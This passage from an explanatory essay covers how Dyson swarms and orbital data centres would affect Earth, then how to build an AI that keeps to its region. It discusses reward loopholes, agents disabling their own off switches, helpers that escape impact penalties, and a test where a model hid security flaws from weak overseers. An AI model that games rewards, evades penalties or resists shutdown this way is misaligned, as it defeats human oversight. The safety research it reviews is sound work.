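The temperature is harder to predict. Clouds, ice and sand reflect much less infrared than visible light, so the Earth might absorb nearly all of the 340 watts per square metre that reach it on average, instead of 240. Its temperature as seen from space would then rise from −18 °C to about 5 °C.

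The ground might still get colder. The greenhouse effect now keeps it about 33 °C warmer than the planet's temperature as measured from space, but only because most sunlight passes through the air and heats the surface. Infrared from a 630 K swarm would warm much of the air directly, and if air high up absorbed most of it, the surface could settle near the temperature measured from space. A cooler swarm, at around 300 K, would emit more of its heat at wavelengths that pass through clear air, so more would reach the ground. A runaway greenhouse might also be possible, because 340 watts per square metre is above the limit of about 300 that a steamy atmosphere can radiate. Working out which effect would dominate would require a proper climate model.

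A small inner swarm could also warm the Earth slightly, even though crops would get less light. For each 1% of sunlight that the swarm replaced with infrared, the Earth might absorb up to one extra watt per square metre, because it reflects less infrared than sunlight.

The Earth would probably freeze if the swarm radiated heat unevenly. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that energy collectors and heat radiators needn't be in the same place. An AI could collect energy near the Sun and beam it to machines far away, or aim its radiators away from the plane in which the planets orbit. If almost no heat reached the Earth, the top 50 metres of the ocean would at first cool by about 3 °C a month, and the land would cool much faster.

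In a milder, intermediate case, the swarm might permanently send a third of its energy out of the solar system, for instance by launching probes, and radiate the rest evenly. The Earth's temperature as seen from space would then be between about −43 °C and −22 °C, depending on how much infrared it reflected.

### A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit

Collectors outside the Earth's orbit can't shade the Earth, but they can still heat it. They radiate some of their waste heat back toward the Sun, and some of that heat reaches the Earth in addition to its normal sunlight.

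*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Ian Marius Peters, 2025) calculates the effects of using solar panels as the collectors. Spheres inside the Earth's orbit would either get too hot to work well or take too much of the Earth's sunlight, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A complete sphere outside the Earth's orbit would work efficiently but make the Earth 140 K hotter.

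Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, between Mars and most of the asteroid belt. pv magazine reports that it would cover 22% of a full sphere and convert 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. That comes to 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, nearly 800 billion times humanity's energy use. Earth would warm by less than 3 K.

Peters thinks even that would need some kind of control over the planet's temperature. He calculated the warming from conservation of energy, and if his figure leaves out climate feedbacks, the real warming could be two or three times larger. The warming also depends on which way the panels radiate. His panels have a black outer side to keep them cool. Panels that radiated equally from both sides would send about 30 watts per square metre back to the Earth, enough to warm it by about 8 °C before feedbacks.

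The swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, over 50 times the mass of the main asteroid belt, and Peters himself called a project of this size "absurd and comical". An AI restricted to asteroids couldn't build it, so this design would also require humans to give up most of a planet.

Distance makes the heat much less of a problem. If the collectors in a complete sphere of radius D radiate equally from both sides, the Earth receives an extra

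L / (4πD²)

watts on every square metre of its surface, where L is the Sun's output. The table also shows how much of the Sun's light an incomplete swarm could catch while returning only 0.24 watts per square metre, the amount used earlier as an example of a cap on industrial heat.

| Distance from the Sun | Heat returned by a complete sphere | Share of sunlight the AI could catch under the cap |
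|---|---|---|
| 2.13 AU | 300 W/m² | 0.16% |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 50 W/m² | 1% |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 1.5 W/m² | 27% |

A complete sphere at Neptune's distance would warm the Earth by only about 1 °C, including feedbacks. But it would need nearly 200 times the collector area of one at 2.13 AU, so an AI would have a strong reason to build closer to the Sun.

### Limits on shade, heat and debris

A rule that the AI must stay in space would permit every swarm described here, including those that would end farming. The rule would also need to set limits on the sunlight and heat that reach the Earth.

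The limit on shade has to cover visible light separately, because a limit on total power alone would allow a swarm to replace all sunlight with infrared. One possible limit is 0.1%, about the amount by which the Sun's brightness varies over its eleven-year cycle, according to Lacki. The comparison isn't perfect, since the shade would be permanent. An AI inside the Earth's orbit could then catch about 3.8 × 10²³ watts, 19 billion times what humanity uses, without leaving any gap. Only a larger swarm would need the complicated steering.

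The swarm's growth makes this limit harder to keep than it looks. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, material takes five years to become collectors, while the swarm doubles every seven months. By the time finished collectors covered 0.1% of the sphere, the AI would have launched enough material to cover nearly half of it. The limit would therefore have to apply to material leaving Mercury as well as to collectors in place.

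Returned heat needs its own limit, in watts absorbed per square metre of the Earth. The limit should apply to the total heat from inner swarms, outer swarms and anything the AI releases on the planet. Otherwise, the AI could use the full allowance several times over. A swarm that radiated away from the Earth could be larger, as long as it didn't block sunlight that the Earth needed.

If the AI stops working, the remaining danger is debris. On random orbits at 1 AU, collectors would hit each other at around 30 kilometres per second, and about 0.3 kilometres per second is enough to break something built like a satellite. Lacki estimates that a complete swarm would destroy itself within about a year. His simulations suggest it could take only about two days, because the fragments from each collision break more collectors. By the same formulas, a swarm covering 0.1% of the sphere would last about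 six years, which might be long enough to regain control or clear the orbits.

The dust could block far more light than the collectors did, since grinding up a sheet exposes the material inside it. Sheets half a millimetre thick covering 0.1% of the sphere could block up to 31% of sunlight if they all became grains one micrometre in radius. Lacki expects the dust to clear quickly, because the grains keep breaking up and sunlight pushes the smallest ones out of the solar system, but even one dark growing season could cause a famine. Sheets one micrometre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg also consider, would block little more light as dust than as intact sheets. A limit on the mass of collectors per square metre, including their supports, would therefore protect the Earth better than a limit on their area alone.

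## Data centres in Earth orbit

So far, only a handful of satellites run AI in orbit. An orbital data centre consists of satellites that carry computers, power them with sunlight and cool them by radiating heat to space. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to commercial satellites, approved a plan by Elon Musk's company SpaceX for up to a million such satellites (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX calls the system Starmind. The company doesn't intend it to divide space between AI and humans, but it is the nearest thing to a test of such a division, because it shows why companies move AI off Earth and how much of the AI's activity still affects people afterwards.

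According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the Sun's full power. A hundred gigawatts of computers in orbit would use about twice as much power as all data centres did in 2024, but that capacity would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's output.

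### Who is building what

The deadlines in SpaceX's licence start easy and become very hard. The company needs one working satellite in its assigned orbit by November 2033, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). It then needs 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, so it would have to add nearly 700 a day in the last two years. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

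The main study of whether data centres in orbit make economic sense is *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. According to the newsletter version, the start-up Starcloud has applied for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. Marcia Smith counts five American companies that need the FCC's approval, and so far only SpaceX has it.

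Working hardware is much scarcer. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 satellites operating by May 2026 and had used them to run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Google's Project Suncatcher is trying to make the links between satellites fast enough to train large AI models. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Commercial laser links between satellites carry only 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link needs to carry about 10,000. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so they would fly the satellites close together to catch more of its light. Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a circle one kilometre in radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. In a laboratory bench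 test, they sent 800 gigabits per second each way.

They also put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to simulate radiation in orbit. Behind shielding, a chip would receive about 750 rads over five years. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000. At the dose rate expected in orbit, radiation would silently corrupt about one answer in three million. That is probably tolerable for a chatbot, but the team doesn't yet know what such errors would do to a long training run.

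### The price of a kilogram

The case for orbit is mostly about energy. A satellite can follow the line between day and night, where it is in sunlight 90 to 95% of the time. Forethought calculates that each square metre of panel there gets an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts of sunlight, compared with 270 to 410 at an excellent site on the ground. The same panel therefore produces three to five times as much energy. (Google's figure of up to eight times is for a panel at middle latitudes, where the ground gets less sun.)

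The advantage depends on the launch price per kilogram, which was about $1,500 when Forethought published its report in May 2026. At around $250, solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on the ground, which needs batteries or gas turbines for nights and bad weather. At around $50, it would be cheaper than any power source on the ground, even solar without the cost of that backup.

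A data centre also needs chips, cooling and a structure to hold them. The table gives Forethought's estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years. The last column leaves out the computing hardware, which costs $25.6 billion in every case.

| Where and how | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
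| Ground, solar with batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, so free sunlight saves less than one might expect. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, a data centre in orbit is about 5% cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground. At $50 it is 18% cheaper, but that figure also assumes a 54% cut in the weight of the hardware.

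A 5% advantage could easily disappear. In the model, operators replace chips every five years both in orbit and on the ground. If operators on the ground kept theirs for a sixth year, they would save about $4.3 billion per gigawatt over a five-year period, more than the advantage of orbit at $100 per kilogram. Satellites are harder to keep in service longer because their solar cells lose about a third of their output in five years. Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* puts the cost of an orbital data centre at twice that of one on the ground.

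Repairs are another uncertainty. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. On the ground, a technician replaces a failed card, but in orbit it stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it are wasted. Forethought assumes that 9% of working chips are lost each year. After five years 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the chips would still work, so the model adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. Meta's failure rate works out to 17% a year, so the 9% presumably counts only failures that permanently disable a chip. Nobody has yet run enough chips in orbit to measure the rate there.

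### Starship and the launch limit

SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket that could plausibly bring the launch price down soon. Forethought estimates that it would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX discarded the rocket after each flight, $93 if both stages flew ten times, and $51 if they flew 25 times. The boosters on SpaceX's older Falcon rockets typically fly about 15 times, but the company doesn't recover the upper stages.

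In May, SpaceX had not yet recovered Starship's upper stage intact. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the rocket reached orbit and released 26 satellites in September 2026, and that the launch tower caught the upper stage as it returned from orbit in November. The catch removes one of the main doubts in the May report, but SpaceX still has to fly the same stage repeatedly without expensive repairs to its heat shield.

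These are SpaceX's own costs, but other companies will pay whatever SpaceX charges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a cost of $60 per kilogram could mean a price of nearly $250 if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. At that price, launching data centres would be worthwhile for SpaceX but not for its customers.

The number of launches matters as much as the price. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit. At 150 tonnes per launch, that is about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which would cost about $62 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. A complete data centre of the same capacity on the ground costs far less. In May, US approvals for Starship's launch sites allowed 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

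According to Васин (2026), in *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»*, Musk has promised 10 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2027, with the first launches early that year. That would take an estimated 2,700 launches, or nearly twenty years at the permitted rate. The promise would not be believable even if SpaceX halved the satellites' weight.

Forethought doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Its slower scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and its faster one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Both assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first.

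### A radiator for one megawatt

People often object that computers in space would overheat. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the size of radiator they need. At 40 °C, or 313 K, an ideal surface radiates

σT⁴ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 313⁴ ≈ 545 W/m²

A flat panel radiates from both sides, which doubles this to 1,090. Forethought assumes a white paint that radiates 92% as well as an ideal surface, so the panel gives off about 1,003 watts per square metre. It also absorbs some sunlight, both directly and reflected from the Earth, and some of the Earth's infrared. After subtracting 137 watts for these, the model gives a net 866 watts. One megawatt then needs

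1,000,000 / 866 ≈ 1,155 m²

or a square 34 metres on a side.

This area is slightly too small because the model applies the paint's 9% absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared as well. A surface that radiates infrared well also absorbs it well, so the infrared figure should be 92%. With that change, the net figure falls to about 818 watts and the area grows to about 1,220 square metres. The correction is only 6%, and an operator could more than make up for it by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun.

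The solar panels are much larger than the radiator. Generating one megawatt takes about 8,100 square metres of panel, assuming the kind of array that SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites use and enough spare capacity to offset five years of wear.

The radiators' weight is a bigger problem than their area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fibre panels could shed about 360, which works out to 2.8 tonnes per megawatt. Hein's forecast of a kilowatt per kilogram would reduce that to one tonne. Each part of the improvement Forethought expects has worked on its own, but no one has flown such a radiator at this scale. If engineers can't improve on the Station's design, the cost in the model rises by $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, which makes orbit more expensive than the grid. The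 consultancy BCG still considers cooling and maintenance in orbit the two main bottlenecks.

### Collisions

The heat from these machines would hardly affect people. If all the heat from 100 gigawatts in orbit reached the Earth, it would add 0.0002 watts per square metre, less than a thousandth of the 0.24 in the earlier example of a cap. Debris is a more serious concern, and Thunder Said Energy considers it the biggest potential obstacle to the idea.

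Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, warned the FCC of a "wall of satellites". SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) replies that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That figure is correct if each ring of satellites fills a tube one kilometre wide. But share of volume is a poor guide to collision risk, because objects on different orbits keep crossing each other's paths at several kilometres per second. In an example layout from the same filing, some rings contain more than 11,000 satellites, which would be about four kilometres apart, a distance each satellite travels in about half a second.

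The satellites in one ring all travel in the same direction, so this is safe as long as they work and nothing else gets in their way. SpaceX's Starlink satellites had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, according to Forethought, and they make over 300,000 automatic manoeuvres a year to avoid close approaches. If a million satellites each manoeuvred as often, they would make more than one manoeuvre every second in total.

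Even with no failures in 27,000 satellite-years, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure per 9,000 satellites a year, at 95% confidence. In a fleet of a million satellites, that would mean up to about 110 failures a year. The Starmind satellites would also be easier to hit because they are bigger.

Air drag brings a dead satellite down from 550 kilometres within several years, but this can take decades from 700 kilometres and centuries from 1,000 kilometres. GeekRadar reports that the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometres. SpaceX must submit a final plan before it uses the other four, which start at 686 kilometres or higher. All 998,240 satellites in the March example were at those higher altitudes, so most of the system may depend on a plan that SpaceX hasn't finished.

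SpaceX says that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit is inactive, and that it will release new satellites at low altitude so that faulty ones don't end up at higher altitudes. If the same share of Starmind's satellites were inactive, it would have about 100 dead satellites at a time. The FCC will get some evidence from the reports SpaceX must file twice a year, which must include how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach.

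### Exhaust and burning satellites

If each satellite lasts five years, 200,000 satellites in a fleet of a million will stop working each year. The FCC normally requires satellites at these altitudes to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work, so about 550 would re-enter each day.

Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide high in the atmosphere, where it may damage the ozone layer or alter temperatures and winds. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres would deposit 30 to 70 times as much as the large satellite fleets now planned, but does not settle how harmful this would be. The estimate could also change a lot depending on the satellites' weight and materials, since the fleet is hypothetical.

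SpaceX has asked to send some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead. The FCC has put off a decision, according to GeekRadar. Leaving dead satellites in orbit around the Earth would keep their metal out of the atmosphere but worsen the debris problem, because they are large objects. Sending them around the Sun would avoid both problems but take more fuel.

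Rocket soot is negligible at present launch rates, but replacing 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres every five years would take about 5,500 Starship launches a year. Forethought thinks the soot could matter at that rate, even though Starship's methane burns more cleanly than most older rocket fuels.

Each launch also burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about as much heat as the computers on board would produce in five months. A satellite that works for five years would therefore keep far more heat off Earth than the launch heat that concerned Zhu and Zhu.

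SpaceX calls orbital data centres the most environmentally responsible way to meet the demand for AI. Forethought estimates that building and replacing them would emit 20 to 45 times less carbon than running data centres on a gas-powered grid, but only two to five times less than using off-grid solar with some gas. A data centre on the ground that used only renewable power would be cleaner still.

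SpaceX concedes that scientists don't fully understand what happens when a satellite burns up on re-entry. It plans to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure the effects, and time some re-entries so that researchers can observe them. This is a sensible way to learn, but the deadlines make it harder, because SpaceX has to finish the second half of the fleet in two years to keep its licence for the whole fleet.

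### Light, heat and radio

A million satellites would change the whole sky for astronomers. In SpaceX's example layout, an average of about 57,000 would be above the horizon at any one place, though the number would vary with latitude. By comparison, a person can see a few thousand stars on a dark night. According to GeekRadar, the American Astronomical Society objects that larger satellites in higher orbits could also stay bright for longer.

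SpaceX aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, a little too faint for most people to see. It is testing ways to shade the panels and radiators and tilt them away from observers. Success would protect the view for people without telescopes. But large telescopes can detect objects millions of times fainter, so the satellites would still leave trails across their images.

Infrared is harder to hide, because a radiator painted to give off little of it wouldn't cool the computers. A radiator at 40 °C shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometres, in a range that passes through the atmosphere and that infrared telescopes on the ground use. Operators can turn the flat sides away from the Earth, but the radiators must still give off the heat in other directions. SpaceX says that no widely accepted limits exist for this infrared and that it is working on some with the US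 National Science Foundation.

Radio should be less of a problem if the system works as designed, because the satellites would normally communicate by laser and use radio only as a backup. The astronomers worry that stray signals from so many transmitters could add up. SpaceX answers that few would transmit at once and that filters would suppress stray signals. It also says Starlink has caused no reported harmful interference to radio astronomy, but that fleet is only about a hundredth the size of the proposed one.

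The FCC cannot enforce any of these promises about brightness. According to Marcia Smith, it decided that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, and the astronomers complain that no other licensing agency can consider them either. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice has accused the FCC of failing to consider environmental harm. The licence regulates the satellites' orbits and frequencies but, like a partition defined only by place, it leaves out several externalities.

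### What keeps the machines tied to Earth

Companies mention the land and water they would save by putting data centres in orbit, but cost will decide whether they do it. In Forethought's model, data centres are cheaper on the ground when launch costs $250 per kilogram, and cheaper in orbit by a margin of 5% when it costs $100. A division between Earth and orbit that depends on so small a margin can reverse if batteries get cheaper or SpaceX raises its prices, and a company could also use both.

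Data centre construction on the ground would probably continue in the meantime. Forethought cites forecasts of about 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030, about 25 times the capacity in orbit in 2031 under its slower scenario. Training large models may also stay on the ground until something like Google's clusters works, while satellites handle jobs that each can do separately, such as answering users' questions.

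Data centres in orbit would replace those on the ground only if chips, rather than energy, were in short supply, because each chip sent to orbit would be one fewer on Earth. Forethought expects chip production to become the tighter limit. But this effect would last only as long as the shortage. After that, cheap energy in orbit would let companies build more AI in total without giving them a reason to close their existing data centres.

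The satellites depend on Earth. Their chips are made here, their replacements have to be launched by rocket, and nearly all their customers are on the ground. If launches stopped, most of the fleet would be gone or worn out within about five years. Forethought adds that data in orbit would be harder to steal, but that the satellites would be easier to destroy than a building on the ground. Unlike Moravec's proposed asteroid colonies, which would grow from local material, the satellites can't make their own replacement parts. That dependence gives humans some control over them, but it would weaken if an AI could mine and manufacture in space.

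Forethought speculates that an AI running its own industrial expansion could move to orbit sooner than today's companies would. But if speed mattered more than cost, it might burn large amounts of oil and gas on the ground, where the equipment is already in place, before moving to orbit.

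## Building an AI that keeps to its region

If an AI made its own spare parts from asteroids, people couldn't shut it down by withholding supplies. Its developers would have to give it a reason to stay away from Earth before they let it go.

Developers set a modern AI system's goals indirectly. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. A limit can therefore fail because the score leaves something out, or because the system learns something slightly different from what the score measures. Most of the theory deals with the score and assumes the system maximises it.

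### Rewarding the use of remote resources

Reser proposed rewarding AI systems during training for choosing resources that people neither use nor rely on, such as deep minerals and asteroids.

Giving an AI a larger reward for using resources from space than for using the Earth's may only change the order in which it takes them. Suppose it gets two points for a tonne of asteroid iron and one point for a tonne of iron from the Earth. It will start with the asteroids, but it will take the Earth's iron later, or both at once if it can, because that iron is still worth a point. To keep it away from the Earth's iron, the designers would have to replace that point with a penalty.

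An AI can also affect what people use. If it earns points only for resources that nobody uses, it gains by getting people to stop using them, for instance by buying a mine and closing it. If the points depend on where iron is when it is counted, the AI could ship iron from the Earth to an asteroid. Real systems have found similar loopholes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions one that deliberately died in a video game to avoid reaching a level where points were harder to get.

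### A hard rule about place

A hard rule would forbid the AI to act inside a region, no matter what it could gain there. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that hard constraints work well when designers know exactly what a system must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general way to prevent side effects. For example, a rule against irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. A region of space is easier to protect with a hard rule than most things are, because designers can specify its coordinates.

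Defining what counts as acting inside the humans' region is harder than defining the region itself. If the rule covers only the AI's own machines, the AI can hire people or build a second AI to enter the region. If it covers every physical effect, the AI can't do anything, since its gravity and radio waves reach the Earth. Anything the AI launches might also drift into the region, so a rule that allowed no risk would forbid all launches. The designers have to choose an acceptable level of risk, and the AI has to estimate the risk of each launch honestly.

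Even an AI that perfectly obeys a rule to stay away from the Earth could harm it from a distance. Suppose an AI in the asteroid belt must never come within two million kilometres of the Earth, and gets one point for each 1% of the Sun's light it catches. Sunlight is about 49 times as strong at Mercury's distance as in the belt, so the AI builds collectors from asteroids and sends them there to catch 1% of the light. The collectors stay more than 90 million kilometres from the Earth, but the Earth loses 1% of its sunlight.

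### Reward minus impact

Instead of forbidding places, designers can charge the AI for its effects:

score = R − λI

R is the reward for the task, I is a measure of the AI's impact, and λ is the weight given to impact.

Suppose the AI blocks I percent of the Earth's sunlight. The table gives the scores of four plans that the AI in the belt might consider. The small numbers are invented, on the assumption that the AI loses 1% of its power by turning collectors aside to leave a gap for the Earth, that a few faulty collectors still block some light, and that dust from the mines blocks a little too.

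| Plan | R | I | Score if λ = 0.005 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collectors in the belt | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Collectors near the Sun, with a gap | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Collectors near the Sun, no gap | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0 | −999 |

If λ is below about 0.01, the AI shades the Earth. Between 0.01 and 990 it leaves a gap, and above 990 it does nothing. No value of λ makes it keep its collectors in the belt, even if the designers intended that.

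In the middle range, a small penalty protects the Earth's sunlight while the AI gives up little, but the collectors also give off heat. If they radiate it evenly in all directions, the Earth gets its full sunlight through the gap plus up to 3.4 watts per square metre of extra infrared. That is 14 times the example cap of 0.24 and would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2.6 °C. The AI ignores this heat because I measures only lost sunlight.

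### Measuring impact more broadly

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests a measure of an AI's impact meant to catch effects nobody thought to list. It would compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on, using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them.

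An AI given the asteroid belt as its region is supposed to have a large impact there, so its designers would have to exempt the belt from any measure that penalizes impact. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a similar exemption for the messages an AI sends to people, and warn that those messages could still be very dangerous. Exempting the belt would carry the same risk, because the AI could build a weapon there without a penalty as long as it expected not to fire it.

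A broad penalty on impact can also discourage an AI from helping. Deflecting an asteroid heading for the Earth would make an enormous difference to people, so a low-impact AI would refuse to do it. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, each with a goal that depends only on what happens if the other is switched off. One calculates the horizontal aim of a laser and the other the vertical aim. Each expects the laser to miss without the other's answer, so its own answer seems to have little impact, but together they hit the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move around and see each other working.

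Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by how many possible states of the world an agent can no longer reach, or can reach only with more difficulty. They call this relative reachability. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, because it rules out more states. Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, instead asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

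I = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i from then on. The other goals can be random, because breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve. In small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and has to avoid damage such as pushing a crate into a corner, five random goals were enough.

Turner and colleagues penalise an AI for gains in ability as well as losses, since an AI that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Mining the asteroid belt would also make an AI much better able to pursue almost any goal, so it would be penalised even though the partition is meant to allow it. The designers would need to measure what people can still do on the Earth, which requires a model of people as well as of the AI.

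None of these measures fully defines low impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the field and concludes that low impact is still hard to formalise.

### Compared with what

An AI's impact has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can lead the AI to cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent whose baseline was the world's starting state took the sushi away, because eating it would be irreversible. Similarly, an AI that had to keep the Earth as it was on launch day would have a reason to stop people from changing it.

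Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. An AI that earned a reward for deflecting an asteroid might later steer another one into the Earth for the same reason.

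The agent can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that it is penalized for each change only once. But it may then miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent had two steps in which to disable its own off switch, and the simplest version of the agent did so. The penalty for disabling it on the first step was only 1 unit before scaling, because the agent could still have disabled it on the second. The penalty would have been 250 if the comparison had been with actually being switched off.

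Looking further ahead helps, but the agent still misses any effect that comes after its forecast ends. In the Mercury plan, material takes five years to become working collectors, so an AI that looked four years ahead would predict no shade from anything it launched today. A longer forecast would include the shade but depend more on the AI's own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about this dependence because an AI that can rewrite itself might change the part that estimates its impact.

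### Successors and crowds

A penalty on one AI doesn't necessarily restrict the other AIs it builds. In an online *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful, Armstrong explains that an agent under an attainable-utility penalty can often build a helper without triggering the penalty, and that the helper can then become very powerful. The penalty measures only what the first agent could do, and that agent can stay inactive while its helper acts.

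Designers could require an AI to give every successor the same rule about keeping to a region, but they would have to define "successor". A factory controller that the AI improves a little each year might never count as one. Copies also become less alike when they redesign themselves, as Moravec expected to happen on the asteroids.

Many obedient AIs can also do harm together. A thousand AIs that each block 0.001% of the Earth's sunlight would together block 1%. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch for one problem rather than a general solution. A shared limit on blocked sunlight would address the problem directly, though the AIs would have to agree on how to divide it.

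### Choosing the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to choose λ by starting with a very large value, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The designer might lower λ a million times with no result, then skip the useful range on the next step and get dangerous behaviour. In the toy case, the AI goes from doing nothing to building its whole swarm near the Sun as λ falls below 990.

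Turner and colleagues found that their agent began to cause damage when λ was small and never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent lost all ability to pursue the other goals and received the full scaled penalty of 1. Its score for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, which was worse than not finishing.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a weight that is certain to be large enough, provided doing nothing is safe and the measure catches every harmful action:

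λ ≥ B / κ

B is the most that any action could gain over doing nothing, and κ is the smallest impact of any harmful action. In the toy case, suppose losing 0.1% of sunlight counts as harm. An AI that could gain at most 1 point would need a λ of 10. One that could capture the whole Sun could gain 100 points and would need a λ of 1,000, which would have stopped it from building anything while it was small. If an AI's goals are insatiable, B keeps growing with its abilities, and so does the λ it needs. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore cap the reward but not the penalty.

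Overman and Bayati's own method adjusts λ as the system works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success to reach a failure rate that people choose in advance. They tested it on 300 real software bugs. An AI model wrote three fixes for each bug, and about half the time it was secretly told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the fixes, and the penalty for each fix depended on how far its scores differed from those of the simplest fix, which was always safe.

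| Target failure rate | Flawed fixes chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Always the simplest fix | 0% | 12.0% |

Weak overseers limited a stronger model quite precisely, but at a 5% target the system fixed half as many bugs as it did without a penalty. The drop in performance varies with the task. In a text adventure game, a 15% target cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

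This method needs failures to learn from. With a 5% target, each failure raises λ by as much as 19 successes lower it, so the system keeps loosening its limit until it fails again. That may be acceptable for software that people test before using, but not for a limit that protects the Earth's sunlight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

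### The boundaries of living things

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wants to protect living systems rather than places. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a living system as an inside and a boundary that together make decisions which keep the system going. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. The boundary has a passive part, through which the world affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the world. A person's eyes are mostly passive, and their hands are mostly active.

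Critch then measures how much the outside world gets past the boundary. Let V be the state of the inside, A and P the active and passive parts of the boundary, and E the environment. The infiltration is

Mut(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where V′ and A′ are the states a moment later, and Mut is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells about another. Infiltration is zero if someone who already knows V, A and P couldn't predict V′ and A′ any better by also knowing E. A letter affects its reader through the eyes, so it causes no infiltration, while a bullet affects the inside directly.

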